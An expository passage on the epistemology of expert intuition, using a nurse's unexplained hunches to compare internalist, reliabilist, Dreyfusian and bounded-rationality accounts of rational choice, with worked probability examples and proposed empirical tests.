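Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have a similar dispute. Internalists hold that everything needed to justify a person's belief must be accessible to that person, according to a widely accepted definition that Feldman and Conee cite in *Internalism Defended*. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the person cannot describe the process.

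A standard example is the chicken-sexer, who sorts newly hatched chicks by sex and is nearly always right but cannot say how. Reliabilists consider the chicken-sexer's beliefs justified, while strict internalists do not, unless the chicken-sexer has some other accessible ground for them.

An experienced nurse may not know which cues make her suspect that a patient is ill, but she usually has a reason to trust her suspicion because she can remember how often blood tests confirmed earlier ones. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a reliable clairvoyant, Norman, who has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he possesses it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. Many people think this belief is irrational, although Norman's power is reliable. A nurse would be in much the same position if she trusted her intuition on her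 first day, before any tests had confirmed it.

Reliabilism also faces the generality problem (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), which is the difficulty of saying which process produced a belief. Suppose a nurse's hunches about infection are right in 72 of 80 cases (90%) and her hunches about which infants will need surgery are right in 10 of 20 (50%), so her hunches are right 82% of the time overall. A hunch about surgery then comes from a fairly reliable process if we class it simply as an intuition, but not if we class it as an intuition about surgery. The narrower class is usually the better guide for a hospital, provided it contains enough cases.

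A hunch can also be too unreliable to justify a belief but reliable enough to justify a choice, because a choice depends on what is at stake. Suppose only one in five of the nurse's suspicions about infection is correct. She should not believe that the baby is infected, but she may be right to ask for a blood test. If the test is accurate and missing an infection is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary test, testing makes sense whenever the chance of infection is above 1%, and here it is 20%.

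*Two Kinds of Cognitive Expertise* (Chudnoff, 2019) separates skill in forming impressions from skill in performing actions. An impression is how something seems to a person, as a straight stick seems bent in water, while an action pursues a goal. The nurse's sense that an infant is ill is an impression, and calling the doctor is an action. Chudnoff uses the distinction to classify skills, but it also suggests a way to preserve part of Dreyfus's view. Perhaps we should ask only whether someone is right to act on an impression, without asking them to justify the impression itself. This works less well for the expert driver, whose foot moves as soon as he feels he is going too fast, because he makes no separate decision that we could assess. We can still ask how he learned the response and whether he would notice if it were wrong.

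### What the word "rational" decides

People could agree on everything the nurse saw, thought and did, and still disagree about whether her choice was rational:

| View | What a rational choice requires | Verdict on a nurse who cannot name her cues |
|---|---|---|
| Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus | Conscious analysis | Neither rational nor irrational |
| Montero and Evans | Reasons the person can state | Rational if she can put her grounds into words |
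| Gobet | Sensible use of a limited mind | Boundedly rational |
| Reliabilism, applied to choices | A process that usually works | Rational if the process is reliable enough for what is at stake |

Much of this disagreement is about what "rational" means. If it means "reached by conscious analysis", then an unanalysed choice is arational by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The Dreyfuses did not mean "arational" as a criticism, since they considered expert intuition superior to calculation.

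The choice of definition can still matter in practice. A hospital that required nurses to state their grounds before calling a doctor might lose early warnings or encourage nurses to make up reasons. A hospital that required only reliability would let them call without giving grounds, but it would have to record how often they were right and how often they missed an infection. The second policy seems better when the call would lead only to a cheap test. If it would lead to a dangerous treatment, the hospital would have good reason to ask for grounds as well, so that someone else could check them.

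Other parts of the dispute are factual. In *Chess and the conscious mind* (2018), Montero argues that players deliberate consciously even when they have only one minute for the whole game. Her evidence includes two small studies and players' own reports, which may be inaccurate. A stronger test would be to interrupt players at random moments, ask what they were thinking, and check whether the moves they mention predict what they play next.

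Hubert Dreyfus also made the factual claim that there may be nothing about a position that could be named as a reason for an expert's move. The nurses' cues show that people who cannot explain a judgment may still be responding to things that others can name. To test how much of experts' knowledge can be put into words, researchers could question experts as thoroughly as possible, build the best rule they can from the answers, and compare its accuracy with the experts' own on new cases. If the rule did as well, the experts' knowledge could probably be put into words. If it did much worse, the questioning would have missed some of their skill, though a better interviewer might still find it.
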